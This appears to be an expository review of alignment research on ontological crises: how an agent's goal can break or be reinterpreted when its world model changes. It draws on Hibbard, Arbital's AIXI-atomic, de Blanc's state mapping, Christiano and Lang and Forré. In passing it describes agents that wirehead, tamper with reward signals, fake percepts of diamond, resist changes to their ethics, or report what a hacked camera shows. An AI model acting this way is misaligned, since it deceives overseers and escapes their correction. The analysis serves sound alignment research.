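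where u₀ scores what happens inside the model. For example, if the goal is for a hidden switch to be on, and the model gives this a probability of 0.8, then u(h) is 0.8.

In Hibbard's simpler example, the world contains an on-off variable s that takes a random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action correctly predicted s, and 0 otherwise. It normally observes s, but it can also overwrite its observation with any value, which serves as a delusion box. If it keeps observing s, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the observation, it can only guess, and it averages 0.5. Overwriting doesn't help because the utility depends on s as the agent's model represents it.

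In another of Hibbard's examples, the agent's goal concerns a variable it never observes. The world has three on-off variables, and the agent sees two of them. The visible pair usually runs through a cycle of seven steps, which two such variables can't produce alone, so the agent infers a third. Its goal is to match its action to "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent can work out the hidden variable a step later from one of the visible ones. Each step has a 1 per cent chance of disrupting the cycle, so an agent that stopped watching would gradually lose track. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model will not use its delusion box.

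Hibbard proves that the agent won't rewrite its utility function to favour delusion, provided that it discounts at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or change its program, and that it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The agent evaluates any change by its present utility function, and by that function this change brings no gain. The proof also covers other utility functions, so a reward-maximising agent would keep its goal too. But that goal is a high reward signal, so the agent would still tamper with whatever sends the signal.

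Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no general proof that agents of this type avoid self-delusion. In a deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model would also have no reason to keep observing, because further observations would tell it nothing new. An agent that uses only the most probable program risks ignoring another model that is almost as probable but disagrees about how much diamond there is. The agent's model may also be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a later note defending the approach, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. The note treats this as a simpler failure than self-delusion, and one that any agent with a bad model faces.

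The proposal mainly assumes that the agent can match the objects in its goal to something in the model it has learned. Designers have to write the goal before that model exists, so they can only supply specifications of the objects, such as descriptions, images or mathematical definitions. For a game like chess, they can program the full model in advance, so no matching is needed. If they know nothing about the environment, Hibbard thinks a model-based utility function is impossible. He places the physical world between these cases and expects designers to know enough about it to write usable specifications.

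In the toy worlds, a phrase about the unobserved variable is enough to identify it because exactly one variable fits. A different model might contain several hidden variables or none. Hibbard gives a more realistic example, a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must then find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard assumes that the utility function includes an algorithm for this but doesn't say how it would work. If the algorithm finds no match, the agent either fails or keeps learning to try to find one. Even if it finds a match, an agent that keeps learning may have to connect the same specification to different parts of a later model.

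## Why does a new picture of the world break a goal?

A goal about the outside world has to refer to something in the agent's model, so the goal can become undefined when the agent learns a better model. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and models the world with classical physics, as moving atoms. Temperature depends only on how the atoms move, so the programmers can write the goal as a function of those movements. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and which may not refer to them at all. The utility function still needs the movements of atoms as its input, but the agent's model no longer provides them.

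The new model may predict every thermometer reading in the region better than the old one, but the agent can't plan with those predictions until it can score them. A real program's behaviour at this point would depend on what its utility function returns when it finds no atoms. If the function returns an error, the agent stops, but if it returns the same number for every outcome, the agent keeps running and treats all outcomes as equally good.

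Most people would say that the region still has a temperature, and that quantum physics explains what temperature is. Utility rebinding is the problem of getting an agent to reinterpret its goal in the same way. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* calls it an open problem for which nobody has even a candidate formula. This is slightly too strong, since de Blanc had already tried a method for translating goals between very small models, though he called it ad hoc.

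### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Programmers who try to write a utility function for diamond may lack two kinds of knowledge. First, they may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, which Arbital calls an unknown substrate. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may be made of particles nobody has discovered. Second, even if they know exactly what diamond is, they may not know how to find it in the agent's model, which Arbital calls an unknown representation. They might open the model and see only a long list of numbers.

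The representation problem is extreme for AIXI because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs with no common format. Arbital describes a program that simulates a large universe, finds an advanced civilisation that evolved there, and gets it to predict AIXI's percepts. To measure diamond with this hypothesis, a utility function would have to locate the civilisation, decode its thinking and find a concept that resembles diamond. Even then, this would work only if the civilisation had already calculated how much diamond AIXI's world contains.

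### The AIXI-atomic thought experiment

Arbital's next example assumes away the representation problem, leaving only the unknown substrate. The programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a variant of AIXI called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulations of universes made of classical atoms. Every simulation represents each atom as an entry with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 entries whose list contains exactly four other type-6 entries. Since the format never varies, this function works on every future the agent considers.

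Arbital's set-up needs two additions. First, classical physics gets some familiar phenomena badly wrong. For example, it predicts that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, an error known as the ultraviolet catastrophe. The programmers may therefore add special rules until the simulations match everything they have observed. Second, a universe of atoms doesn't specify where the agent is or what it perceives, so each simulated universe contains a single hypercomputer, an idealised machine of unlimited power, that runs the agent. A fixed rule converts the simulated light reaching the agent's webcam into webcam data. This rule is a ready-made bridge hypothesis, and it sets aside most of the problem of naturalised induction.

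From here AIXI-atomic works as AIXI does, except that it maximises the expected diamond count over some finite period instead of reward.

Suppose an indestructible hypercomputer of this kind existed in our universe and ran this agent. Eventually the webcam would show experiments whose results depend on nuclei and quantum effects. A person who wanted diamonds would switch to nuclear physics and decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. AIXI-atomic has no nuclear hypotheses, but it can still explain the data, because a computer made of classical atoms can simulate quantum physics. According to Arbital, the simplest remaining hypothesis is probably a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates our physics and controls what the webcam shows.

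According to this hypothesis, a diamond in our world is only data in the giant computer's memory. The utility function counts carbon entries with four carbon neighbours, and a simulated diamond contains none. Covering a planet with diamond therefore adds nothing to the count unless it affects the atomic universe outside the simulation. The agent acts to maximise diamond in that outer universe, which exists only in its hypotheses. Arbital says only that the resulting behaviour is not obvious.

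### A calculation with constant utility

Arbital argues that adding nuclear and quantum hypotheses to AIXI-atomic does not fix it if its utility function is constant on those hypotheses. An agent that believes in quantum worlds but gives them all the same utility behaves exactly like one that gives them no probability.

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.999 to quantum worlds, where its utility function finds no type-6 objects and always returns the same number c. It gives probability 0.001 to atomic worlds that contain a giant simulator. The agent can either build diamond factories or send a strange signal that might influence the universe outside the simulator.

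| Action | Utility in quantum worlds (0.999) | Utility in atomic worlds (0.001) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build factories | c | 10 | 0.999c + 0.010 |
| Send signal | c | 12 | 0.999c + 0.012 |

The agent sends the signal, even if it is almost certain that the factories would produce a million units of diamond and the signal none. The value of c makes no difference, since the agent can't change which physics is true and c therefore adds the same amount to both options. With a correctly rebound utility function, the factories would have an expected utility of about 999,000, far more than the signal, and the agent would choose them.

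More evidence for quantum physics doesn't help either. If the probability of atomic worlds falls to one in a billion, the gap between the options shrinks, but the agent still chooses the signal. If the probability falls to exactly zero, the agent becomes indifferent between all its actions. AIXI-atomic, which gives atomic worlds all the probability, compares 12 with 10 and also chooses the signal. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the agent having false beliefs about physics.

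Programmers who know quantum mechanics could avoid this particular mistake, but according to Arbital, people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. If a design fails catastrophically whenever its programmers are wrong about fundamental physics, they should at least record that it depends on their being right.

### Why rebinding involves judgements of value

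The obvious rule for rebinding is that if something valuable turns out to be made of parts, the agent should value those parts, suitably arranged, as it valued the whole. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends this rule as a default, using the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that the universe contains no real warmth and that their sensation of it was an illusion, or that warmth is the motion of particles and warm water was warm all along. *Rescuing the utility function* recommends the second conclusion and compares the first to the despair some people feel on learning that everyone they love is made of atoms. Human desires attach automatically to our built-in mental picture of other people, but not to a picture of particles.

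Arbital presents the rule as a claim about what one ought to value, because consistency alone can't establish it. A being that has stopped caring about warmth is consistent and doesn't want to start again, and a being that values the motion of particles is also consistent. Someone unsure which of these to become can't decide just by wanting to be consistent. An agent that assigns the same utility to every quantum world is consistent too, so we have no reason to expect it to notice a problem and repair its goal.

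The default also gives no clear answer when an old term covers several things. If the people in the example had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing, they would have to decide whether to value both physical properties or change their minds about one. They might also have built a theory on a false belief, for example that warmth is valuable because it consists of a fluid called caloric. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the closest thing that does, which might be electricity. A more appealing option, according to Arbital, is to go back to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory. A hand-coded utility function doesn't allow this, because there are no earlier feelings behind it.

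A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons faces the same sort of question, because it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. No experiment can settle this, since the agent already knows how carbon-14 behaves.

The choice seems trivial for diamond, but Arbital compares it to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning someone whose interests we should care about a great deal. We can easily avoid this question as long as we think of persons as indivisible wholes. Once we know that minds depend on brains with many parts, we can describe a being that has some of the relevant parts and not others. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language, but it can reason about means and ends and has some empathy. We could agree on these facts and still disagree about how much a chimpanzee's interests matter. If a programmer redefines "person" in terms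 of brain regions, the new definition will determine whether chimpanzees count as persons, even if the programmer never thought about them.

Arbital suggests that one could separate a purely formal part of the problem from these judgements. For example, one could ask how an agent should redefine carbon in a world with only one isotope, or look for a rule that counts at least carbon-12 as carbon and reports doubtful cases to people. Even if this separation works and the formal part is solved, someone would still have to judge the doubtful cases.

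The blog post *Ontological Crises* (Bayesian Investor, 2018) describes a case in which even people may not know what answer they want. A programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms builds an AI on the principle that only people who exist now matter morally. The programmer then dies, and the AI won't accept changes to its ethics from anyone else. Later, when humans have begun to settle other galaxies, the AI has to apply the principle using a relativistic model of the universe.

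In relativity, observers who move at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening now. At everyday speeds the disagreement is about v × d / c², where v is the difference in speed, d is the distance and c is the speed of light. The Earth's rotation carries a point on the equator at about 465 metres per second. For a galaxy 100 million light-years away, this shifts "now" by up to 155 years in either direction. If the AI uses its own frame of reference to define "now", settlers in that galaxy could start and stop mattering morally as the Earth rotates. Two copies of the AI with very different velocities could disagree by centuries about when the settlers begin to count, while agreeing on all the facts.

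The AI could instead adopt one standard frame, but the choice of frame looks arbitrary. It could count only people born within its past light cone, the region from which light could already have reached it, or count everyone born outside its future light cone. It might also decide that the time of a person's birth is morally irrelevant, or try to guess what the programmer would have wanted if he had given up the principle. Bayesian Investor finds all of these somewhat counterintuitive but doesn't claim to show that any of them is wrong. Using the AI's own frame stays closest to the criterion the programmer intended, while the other options depend on why he held the principle. An agent that has only the utility function can't take those reasons into account.

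### Asking the programmers

An agent that doesn't know how to reinterpret its goal could ask the people who wrote it. But it has to find those people in its new model of the world, so its concept of "programmer" has to survive the change of ontology too. In an example from Arbital, an agent's goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, but its new model contains only quantum fields. The agent can no longer interpret its goal or identify the programmers it could ask for help.

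The designers could define the programmers through percepts, for example as whoever types at a particular keyboard. This avoids the problem but brings back the difficulties of goals about percepts, since the agent could take over the keyboard. A more general definition would let the agent recognise the programmers through new cameras, but the agent would then have to identify them in each new model of the world. Arbital concludes that both definitions rely on an unsolved problem. Programmers may still be easier to identify than diamond, because the agent could look for whatever caused its own code to exist.

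### Changes of representation come before new physics

According to Arbital, a real diamond maximiser would run into ontological crises long before any revolution in physics. No practical agent could model the whole world atom by atom. Like an engineer, it would need a model with several levels, using wings to predict whether an aeroplane will fly and atoms to predict how its metal will corrode. Such an agent will often find more efficient ways to represent the same things, and each new representation can disconnect the utility function from what it is supposed to count.

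Suppose an agent first stores a diamond as a list of all its atoms. It then notices that the atoms form a repeating pattern, and saves memory by storing one small block of atoms and the number of times the block repeats. Its beliefs about diamond haven't changed. But a function that counts carbon entries will now count a handful of atoms instead of trillions of trillions, and will value the diamond far less. The programmers could prevent this by forbidding the agent to change its representation, but that would remove much of what makes it capable.

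One hope in the Arbital article was that a good theory of models with several levels would help. If an agent's high-level concept of diamond were connected to carbon atoms at a lower level, its goal could stay attached to the concept while the lower level changed. But according to the article, there was no known proposal at the time for combining such models with probability theory, even with unlimited computing power. Later work on natural latents pursues a related hope, that different models will share some of their concepts.

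### Finding diamond again in each new model

A utility function that refers to a fixed place in the model will fail whenever the model changes. Arbital therefore considers writing a program that searches the model for diamond and running it again after every change. Programmers could write this search only if they understood the language of the agent's hypotheses. For example, they could require every hypothesis to be a causal model, which describes objects and their effects on one another. Causal models could still explain any computable stream of percepts, so the agent would keep much of AIXI's generality. The hope is that the simplest accurate causal model would already treat diamond as a natural category.

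The program could then look for diamond by its structure. It would search for objects made of six parts of each of three kinds, where each object bonds to four similar ones in a tetrahedral arrangement. The objects' labels and storage locations in the model wouldn't matter. The programmers would need to know enough physics to write the description, so the method helps more with an unknown representation than with an unknown substrate.

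The program could also look for the cause of pictures that people have labelled as diamonds. This requires less physics, but the pictures have many causes, including the light that reached the camera, the stones themselves and the geological pressure that formed them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warned that an agent advanced enough to imagine distant superintelligences may also conclude that one of them is simulating it and choosing its percepts. The most probable cause of a diamond picture would then be whatever that superintelligence had decided it should be.

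The choice of language also doesn't rule out the failure of AIXI-atomic. If the real world has no natural description as a causal model of the permitted kind, the best hypothesis may be a causal model of a computer that simulates the real world. The program would then find no diamond in that model, or find diamond only in the imaginary world around the computer.

### Christiano's objection

In comments under Arbital's article, Christiano doubted that ontology identification was a useful way to describe the problem. The serious proposals he knew of for specifying an advanced AI's goal were indirect. They defined the AI's behaviour in terms of what it perceives, and didn't try to pick out an object such as a programmer in its ontology. He expected even a formal account of language learning to work this way. The AI would use its percepts to learn how words correspond to a world it initially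 knows nothing about, without anyone attaching each noun to part of a model by hand.

An AI that has learned what "programmer" means in this way can use the same method to learn it again after its theory of physics changes. Christiano thought it more likely that the AI wouldn't have to, because its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics, and would even help it choose between physical theories. Similarly, people used the word "water" long before they knew about hydrogen and oxygen, and they still knew what it referred to after they learned what water was made of. The fact that water exists and can be split was also useful evidence for chemists.

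Christiano agreed that goals written directly into a fixed ontology would fail, but he thought they were clearly unsatisfactory for other reasons. Six months and several discussions later, he still considered this objection serious, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it independently. By then he suspected that the problem was an artefact of the diamond example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to specify a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. Everyone agrees that this approach won't work for human values, and he thought it almost as obvious that it won't work for diamond. When he pressed people at MIRI, everyone he had talked to turned to some subtler justification, which he had never seen explained in detail in public. He accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but found this a very strange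 way to describe it.

The objection weakens the apparent case from AIXI-atomic. The thought experiment shows that one kind of hand-coded goal fails, but Christiano never defended that kind. Arbital's points about changes of representation and about asking the programmers are more relevant, because they also concern agents that don't get their whole goal from a hand-coded formula.

### Do learned goals have the same problem?

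*A sketch of a value learning sovereign* examines an AI that learns what people want by watching how they behave. If it assumes that people plan using the AI's own ontology, it may take their mistakes for preferences. For example, someone who doesn't know quantum physics may make a mistake that no one with the AI's model would make. It would be more realistic to assume that people have an ontology of their own and to learn that too. But then the AI has human values expressed in human concepts, and it plans in terms of different ones. It could evaluate its plans within the human model, but it would lose the benefit of predicting better than people can. To use its own predictions, it needs a way to connect the two ontologies. *The Pointers Problem* makes the more general point that even if we could extract human values and beliefs exactly, an AI wouldn't automatically know how to optimise them.

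A critic in the discussion of the *Sketch* replied that it is still pointless to work on ontology identification separately. The harder problem is to infer what people want from behaviour that is full of mistakes. Using the wrong ontology is one source of mistakes, so a method that handles mistakes correctly will probably handle this one too. The poster mostly agreed, and became more interested in approaches that avoid ontology identification. One remaining reason to study it was that an AI might have concrete physical tasks, such as maximising diamond, that don't require it to learn human values in general.

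In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano himself later identified a more specific risk in learning what words refer to from percepts. Suppose we train an AI to say whether there is a cat in a room. We want it to consult its own model of the room and translate the result into human concepts. It might instead predict what the camera will show and report what a person would conclude from the picture. Both methods give the same answers while the camera works, so training on such cases can't distinguish them. If someone hacks the camera to show a cat that isn't there, only the first method gives the right answer. Christiano argues that the second method may be simpler, because it needs no translation, and that training may therefore favour it. He calls this argument shaky but thinks the problem is probably real.

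If the argument is right, an AI can learn a word such as "cat" from percepts without learning to refer to the thing we meant. Better physics wouldn't correct this, because the AI's concept would be "whatever looks like a cat to people", which would survive the change of theory. If an agent meant to maximise diamond made the same mistake, it would again fake the percepts of diamond instead of making diamond.

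The post is more optimistic about the ontology mismatch itself. It considers an AI whose model includes tiny machines that people have no concept of. These machines could threaten people only through effects that people care about and can describe. The post therefore tentatively concludes that an ontology mismatch isn't a fundamental problem, as long as people have AI help that can keep up with whatever is causing the trouble. This reasoning relies on people remaining able to learn about the machines and change their instructions. It is less reassuring about an agent that pursues a fixed goal across the universe, because people may be unable to correct it later.

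Doubtful cases also limit what Christiano's argument can establish. The agent's beliefs about what "carbon" refers to may well adjust when it discovers neutrons, but it cannot learn from any percept whether to value carbon-14. It would have to learn how people make such judgements or ask them. A contributor to the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raised a related puzzle about systems that learn to identify things from a limited set of human answers to objective questions. If correct identification in new cases depends on our values, and the answers contain no information about our values, it is unclear where that information comes from. Another participant suggested that it comes from the assumption that there is a true boundary to find, but that assumption is disputed for carbon-14 and chimpanzees.

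The exchange did not settle whether ontology identification is a separate problem for learned goals or one that any good learning method would solve. Christiano gave a reason to expect learned references to survive a change of physics, but no formal model of an agent in which they do, and in a later post he gave a reason they might go wrong. The most fully worked-out example on the other side, AIXI-atomic, has a hand-coded goal rather than a learned one. The poster of the *Sketch* suggested that a few researchers might produce useful models of diamond maximisation within a few years. A model that kept its concept of diamond while it learned new physics would help settle the question, especially if it had learned the concept from percepts.

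## Can a goal be translated by mapping the new model onto the old one?

An agent could keep its old goal if it could find a counterpart in its old model for every state of its new one. It would then value each new state as much as it used to value the counterpart. De Blanc turned this idea into a procedure for small models. He imagined that programmers would write a utility function for one model they understood and that, before anyone switched the agent on, a program would translate it to all the other models the agent might adopt.

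### Models and maps

De Blanc works with finite-state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the model receives an action, moves to a state and outputs a sensor reading. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the reading depends only on the new state. Both can involve chance.

Two kinds of matrix describe the model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose column for a state lists the probabilities of the states that x could lead to from there. The model also has an output matrix A, whose column for a state lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in that state. Below, the subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

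The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it can send a new state to several old states with different probabilities. If U is the utility function on the old states, the translated goal is U∘φ (φ first, then U). It gives each new state j the average utility of its counterparts:

U′(j) = Σ φ(i, j) × U(i), summed over all old states i.

The result depends entirely on φ, for which de Blanc sets three conditions. First, φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. Second, if the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in the names of their states, φ should be a renaming that turns one into the other. Third, if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be such a renaming. The third condition matters most in practice, because an agent gains nothing by switching to a renamed copy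 of its old model. De Blanc expects it to be useful because both models should resemble the reality they describe, and therefore each other.

### Measuring the fit

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, to predict what action x does in the new model using the old one, one translates the new state into old states with φ, applies T₀ˣ, and translates back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what T₁ˣ gives directly. The sensor readings should also match, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

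De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which shows how badly a forecast q does when the true probabilities are p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i × log₂(p_i / q_i), summed over all outcomes i.

A perfect forecast has a divergence of 0. If an outcome is certain and the forecast gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit, and if the forecast gives it a quarter, 2 bits. If the forecast gives no probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then looks for the pair of maps that minimises

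Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where both sums run over the actions x. (The formula displayed in his paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows his explanation in the text.)

### The long corridor

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

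De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, a method that starts from random numbers and keeps making small improvements until it finds no more. The best of 10 runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, and the new middle square maps to the two old middle squares with almost equal probability. The original utilities are (0, 0, 0, 1), so the translated utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

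The fit is far from perfect, because the old corridor of four squares can't behave exactly like the new one of five. In the new model, an agent that steps right from square 2 moves to square 3. In the simulation, φ sends new square 2 to old square 2, and the old model moves it to old square 3. The published φ⁻¹ then gives a probability of 0.715 to new square 4 and only 0.283 to the correct square, a divergence of about 1.8 bits. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends, but the middle square of the new corridor returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to end up on one of its neighbours.

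### What a half-valued square means

The same φ can translate any other goal defined on the old corridor:

| Goal | Old utilities | Translated utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Stay off the ends | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0) |
| Get as far right as possible | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 2, 2.494, 3, 4) |
| Stand on the second square | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0) |

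The goal of staying off the ends translates well, since both counterparts of the middle square satisfy it. The 0.999 comes from rounding in the published matrix. Averaging also makes sense for the goal of getting as far right as possible, since the middle square is about halfway between its neighbours.

The goal of standing on the second square is more doubtful. If the programmers wanted the agent one step from the left wall, the middle square should be worth nothing. If they wanted it in the left half of the corridor but away from the wall, they would have to decide whether the middle belongs to the left half. It is hard to think of an intention that makes the middle square worth 0.503. The number looks like the probability that the middle square is really old square 2, but the agent no longer believes in the old squares, so there is no such fact to be uncertain about.

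An agent that can easily reach the second square will go there anyway. But suppose it must choose between the middle square for certain and a gamble that gives it a 50 per cent chance of the second square and otherwise puts it at the right end. The middle square is worth 0.503 and the gamble 0.5, so it takes the middle square. If the programmers wanted it one step from the wall, this is the wrong choice.

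Colthurst (2013) also objected that U(φ(x)) can turn a smooth goal into a step function. If one square of the old model corresponds to ten positions in the new one, the translated utility stays flat for ten positions and then jumps. A commenter replied that φ is stochastic, so the translated utility has to be an average over old states. An average can smooth out the steps if φ spreads the positions near a boundary over both squares, as it does in the corridor. But φ comes from comparing how the models behave, without using the goal, so nothing ensures that it smooths the goals that should be smooth and leaves the others sharp.

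### Structure as the only guide

De Blanc's criterion uses only transitions and sensor readings. Suppose the old model has only two states, and a sealed box holds a diamond in one and a piece of glass in the other. The agent can only wait, the box looks the same either way, and its contents never change. The new model also has two permanent states that look the same. One map sends diamond to diamond and glass to glass, and another swaps them. Both maps satisfy de Blanc's conditions with a total divergence of 0, because only labels distinguish the states, and the map has to ignore labels. The map that swaps them makes a diamond maximiser value glass.

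In a richer model, the agent could break the tie by opening the box and testing the contents. But a goal about the whole universe also covers objects that the agent may never test. The agent can tell these apart only by their structure in the model, so the model has to connect them to things that behave differently.

Half of the criterion's terms also treat the old model as true. They reward maps that let the new model reproduce the old model's predictions, including those the agent has just found to be false. This does little harm if the old model was nearly right, but the larger the mistake, the less the two models resemble each other and the less their structure can guide the translation. Demski and Garrabrant note that even models of the same world at different levels don't line up perfectly and may seriously contradict each other.

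De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and lists several further limits. Hill-climbing found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves although a better one may exist elsewhere. The corridor is symmetrical but the best published result isn't quite, so its mirror image must score equally well. The structure of the models therefore doesn't determine a single answer.

The search is also intractable for large models. In the corridor, the two maps together have 31 numbers that can vary freely. A model that describes the world by 100 independent yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 states, so a map between two such models would have about 10^60 entries. De Blanc leaves open how to find maps between models that are large and structured, that are continuous, or that have time steps of different lengths. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. A goal stated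 in percepts likewise depends on the sensors staying the same.

### Translating features

Translating features instead of whole states makes the problem smaller. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea for AI systems that learn from human ratings. The aim is to recover what people value even when they misunderstand what they are rating.

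In their model, a trajectory ξ is a complete sequence of states and actions. The human's ontology λ is a function that lists how strongly each feature the human cares about is present in ξ. The value of ξ is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by a weight that shows how much the human likes the feature. The AI has its own features and its own ontology, λ̂. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the AI's description of every trajectory into the human's:

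Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for all ξ.

Like φ, the matrix maps the newer description to the older one. Such a matrix exists exactly when each human feature is a weighted sum of the AI's features, with the same weights on every trajectory.

As an example, suppose the AI's features are grams of carbon crystal, c, and grams of glass, g. The human thinks in terms of grams of diamond, which equals c, and the total weight of stones, which equals c + g. The translation therefore has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the human gives diamond a weight of 3 and total weight a weight of −1, because heavy stones are a nuisance to store, the value is

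3c − (c + g) = 2c − g.

In the AI's features, the same goal has weights 2 and −1. A trajectory with 5 grams of carbon crystal and 4 grams of glass is worth 6 by either formula.

Now suppose the human cares about purity, c / (c + g). One gram of each material gives a purity of 0.5, and so do two grams of each. But any linear function doubles when both amounts double, so no linear translation exists, even though the AI has all the information it needs to calculate purity.

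### Translating mistaken beliefs

People rate what they believe happened. Lang and Forré therefore add a function ε that lists how strongly the human believes each feature to be present after an observation o, and a matching function ε̂ in the AI's features. A translation is belief-compatible if it also satisfies

Ψε̂(o) = ε(o) for all o.

Suppose the human sees a photograph of a 4-gram piece of glass and takes it for a diamond. The human believes there are 4 grams of diamond and 4 grams of stones, and so rates it 3 × 4 − 4 = 8. For the translation to be belief-compatible, ε̂ has to make the same mistake and describe the photograph as 4 grams of carbon crystal. The AI can then correctly infer from the rating that carbon crystal is worth 2 per gram. If ε̂ accurately describes the photograph as 4 grams of glass, the AI will instead infer that glass is worth 2 per gram.

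Lang and Forré define a human belief model as the features, the two functions and the range of goals the human might have. A morphism from the human's belief model to the AI's is a matrix Φ that translates goals by converting weights on the human's features into weights on the AI's. It has to preserve the value of every trajectory and the rating of every observation, and turn every goal the human might have into one the AI's model allows. In the example, it takes (3, −1) to (2, −1). A morphism exists exactly when the AI's model covers the human's, meaning the AI's model can express every goal the human might have with the same values and ratings. Swapping the rows and columns of a belief-compatible Ψ gives such a Φ, provided the AI's model allows the resulting goals.

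### What designers would have to know

Lang and Forré need to assume that Ψ exists, but nobody has to find it. Designers would fit weights to the AI's features so that the weights and ε̂ together reproduce the human's ratings. They would then apply the same weights to λ̂ to evaluate what really happens. An agent that kept the ratings could, in principle, fit new weights whenever it adopted a new model, so its goal wouldn't depend on a map between its old and new models.

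The designers do need λ̂ and ε̂, and both are hard to obtain. If people care whether a proof is correct, the AI's features have to contain this information even for proofs that no person can check. ε̂ has to reproduce human errors, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest prompting a language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. Where people make mistakes only because they can't see all the relevant information, the AI could use the same limited observations.

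The ratings also have to cover every feature that matters. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates pieces of code, one of which contains a security vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice. The ratings are compatible with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Adding a single piece of code in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even if the evaluator still misses the first vulnerability, as long as ε̂ represents that mistake.

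Lang and Forré report no experiments. They cite sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity linearly into features people can interpret, as evidence that linear translations may exist. They assume that translations are exact and that goals are weighted sums of features, and they leave approximate and non-linear versions to later work.

A more basic difficulty is that the definition of Ψ assumes the human's ontology already gives an answer for every trajectory. If people have never decided whether a crystal of carbon-14 is diamond, λ has no settled value for Ψ to match in that case.

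### Exact maps and causal maps

Other recent work offers stricter tests of whether one model corresponds to another. *ASPECT* (2026), a method for reusing a learned skill in a similar task, defines an exact map between decision problems. If h sends each new state s to an old one, then for every action a

R₁(s, a) = R₀(h(s), a) and T₁(s′ | s, a) = T₀(h(s′) | h(s), a).

The first equation requires equal rewards. An agent in an ontological crisis has no rewards for its new states yet, so it could use this equation to define them, much as de Blanc does with U∘φ. The second equation requires equal transition probabilities, and it fails for the corridor. The new left end must map to the old left end, the only old square where stepping left changes nothing. Stepping right from there, the first four new squares must map to the four old ones in order, and the fifth must map to the old right end along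 with the fourth. But stepping left from the fifth new square leads to the fourth, which also maps to the old right end, while in the old model a step left leaves the right end. No exact map exists, so an agent in this position needs an approximate one like de Blanc's.

A map can also lose distinctions. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) represents one agent's understanding of another's concepts as a linear map, under which any concept sent to zero becomes unintelligible to the receiver. De Blanc's φ loses distinctions in a similar way because it maps five squares to four. Whatever the old goal was, the translated value of the middle square is always about halfway between the values of its neighbours, so no goal from the old corridor can translate into the goal of standing on the middle square and not on the squares beside it.

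Several proposals compare causal models, which describe how variables affect one another and what happens when someone changes one. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) uses a map that sends variables in a detailed model to variables in a coarser one, and their values to coarser values. For example, the speeds of many molecules might become a single temperature. Such a map is interventionally consistent if, roughly, intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same outcome as summarising first and then making the matching intervention in the coarse model. This is a stricter condition than similar predictions, and an agent that plans by imagining its own actions needs a map that meets it.

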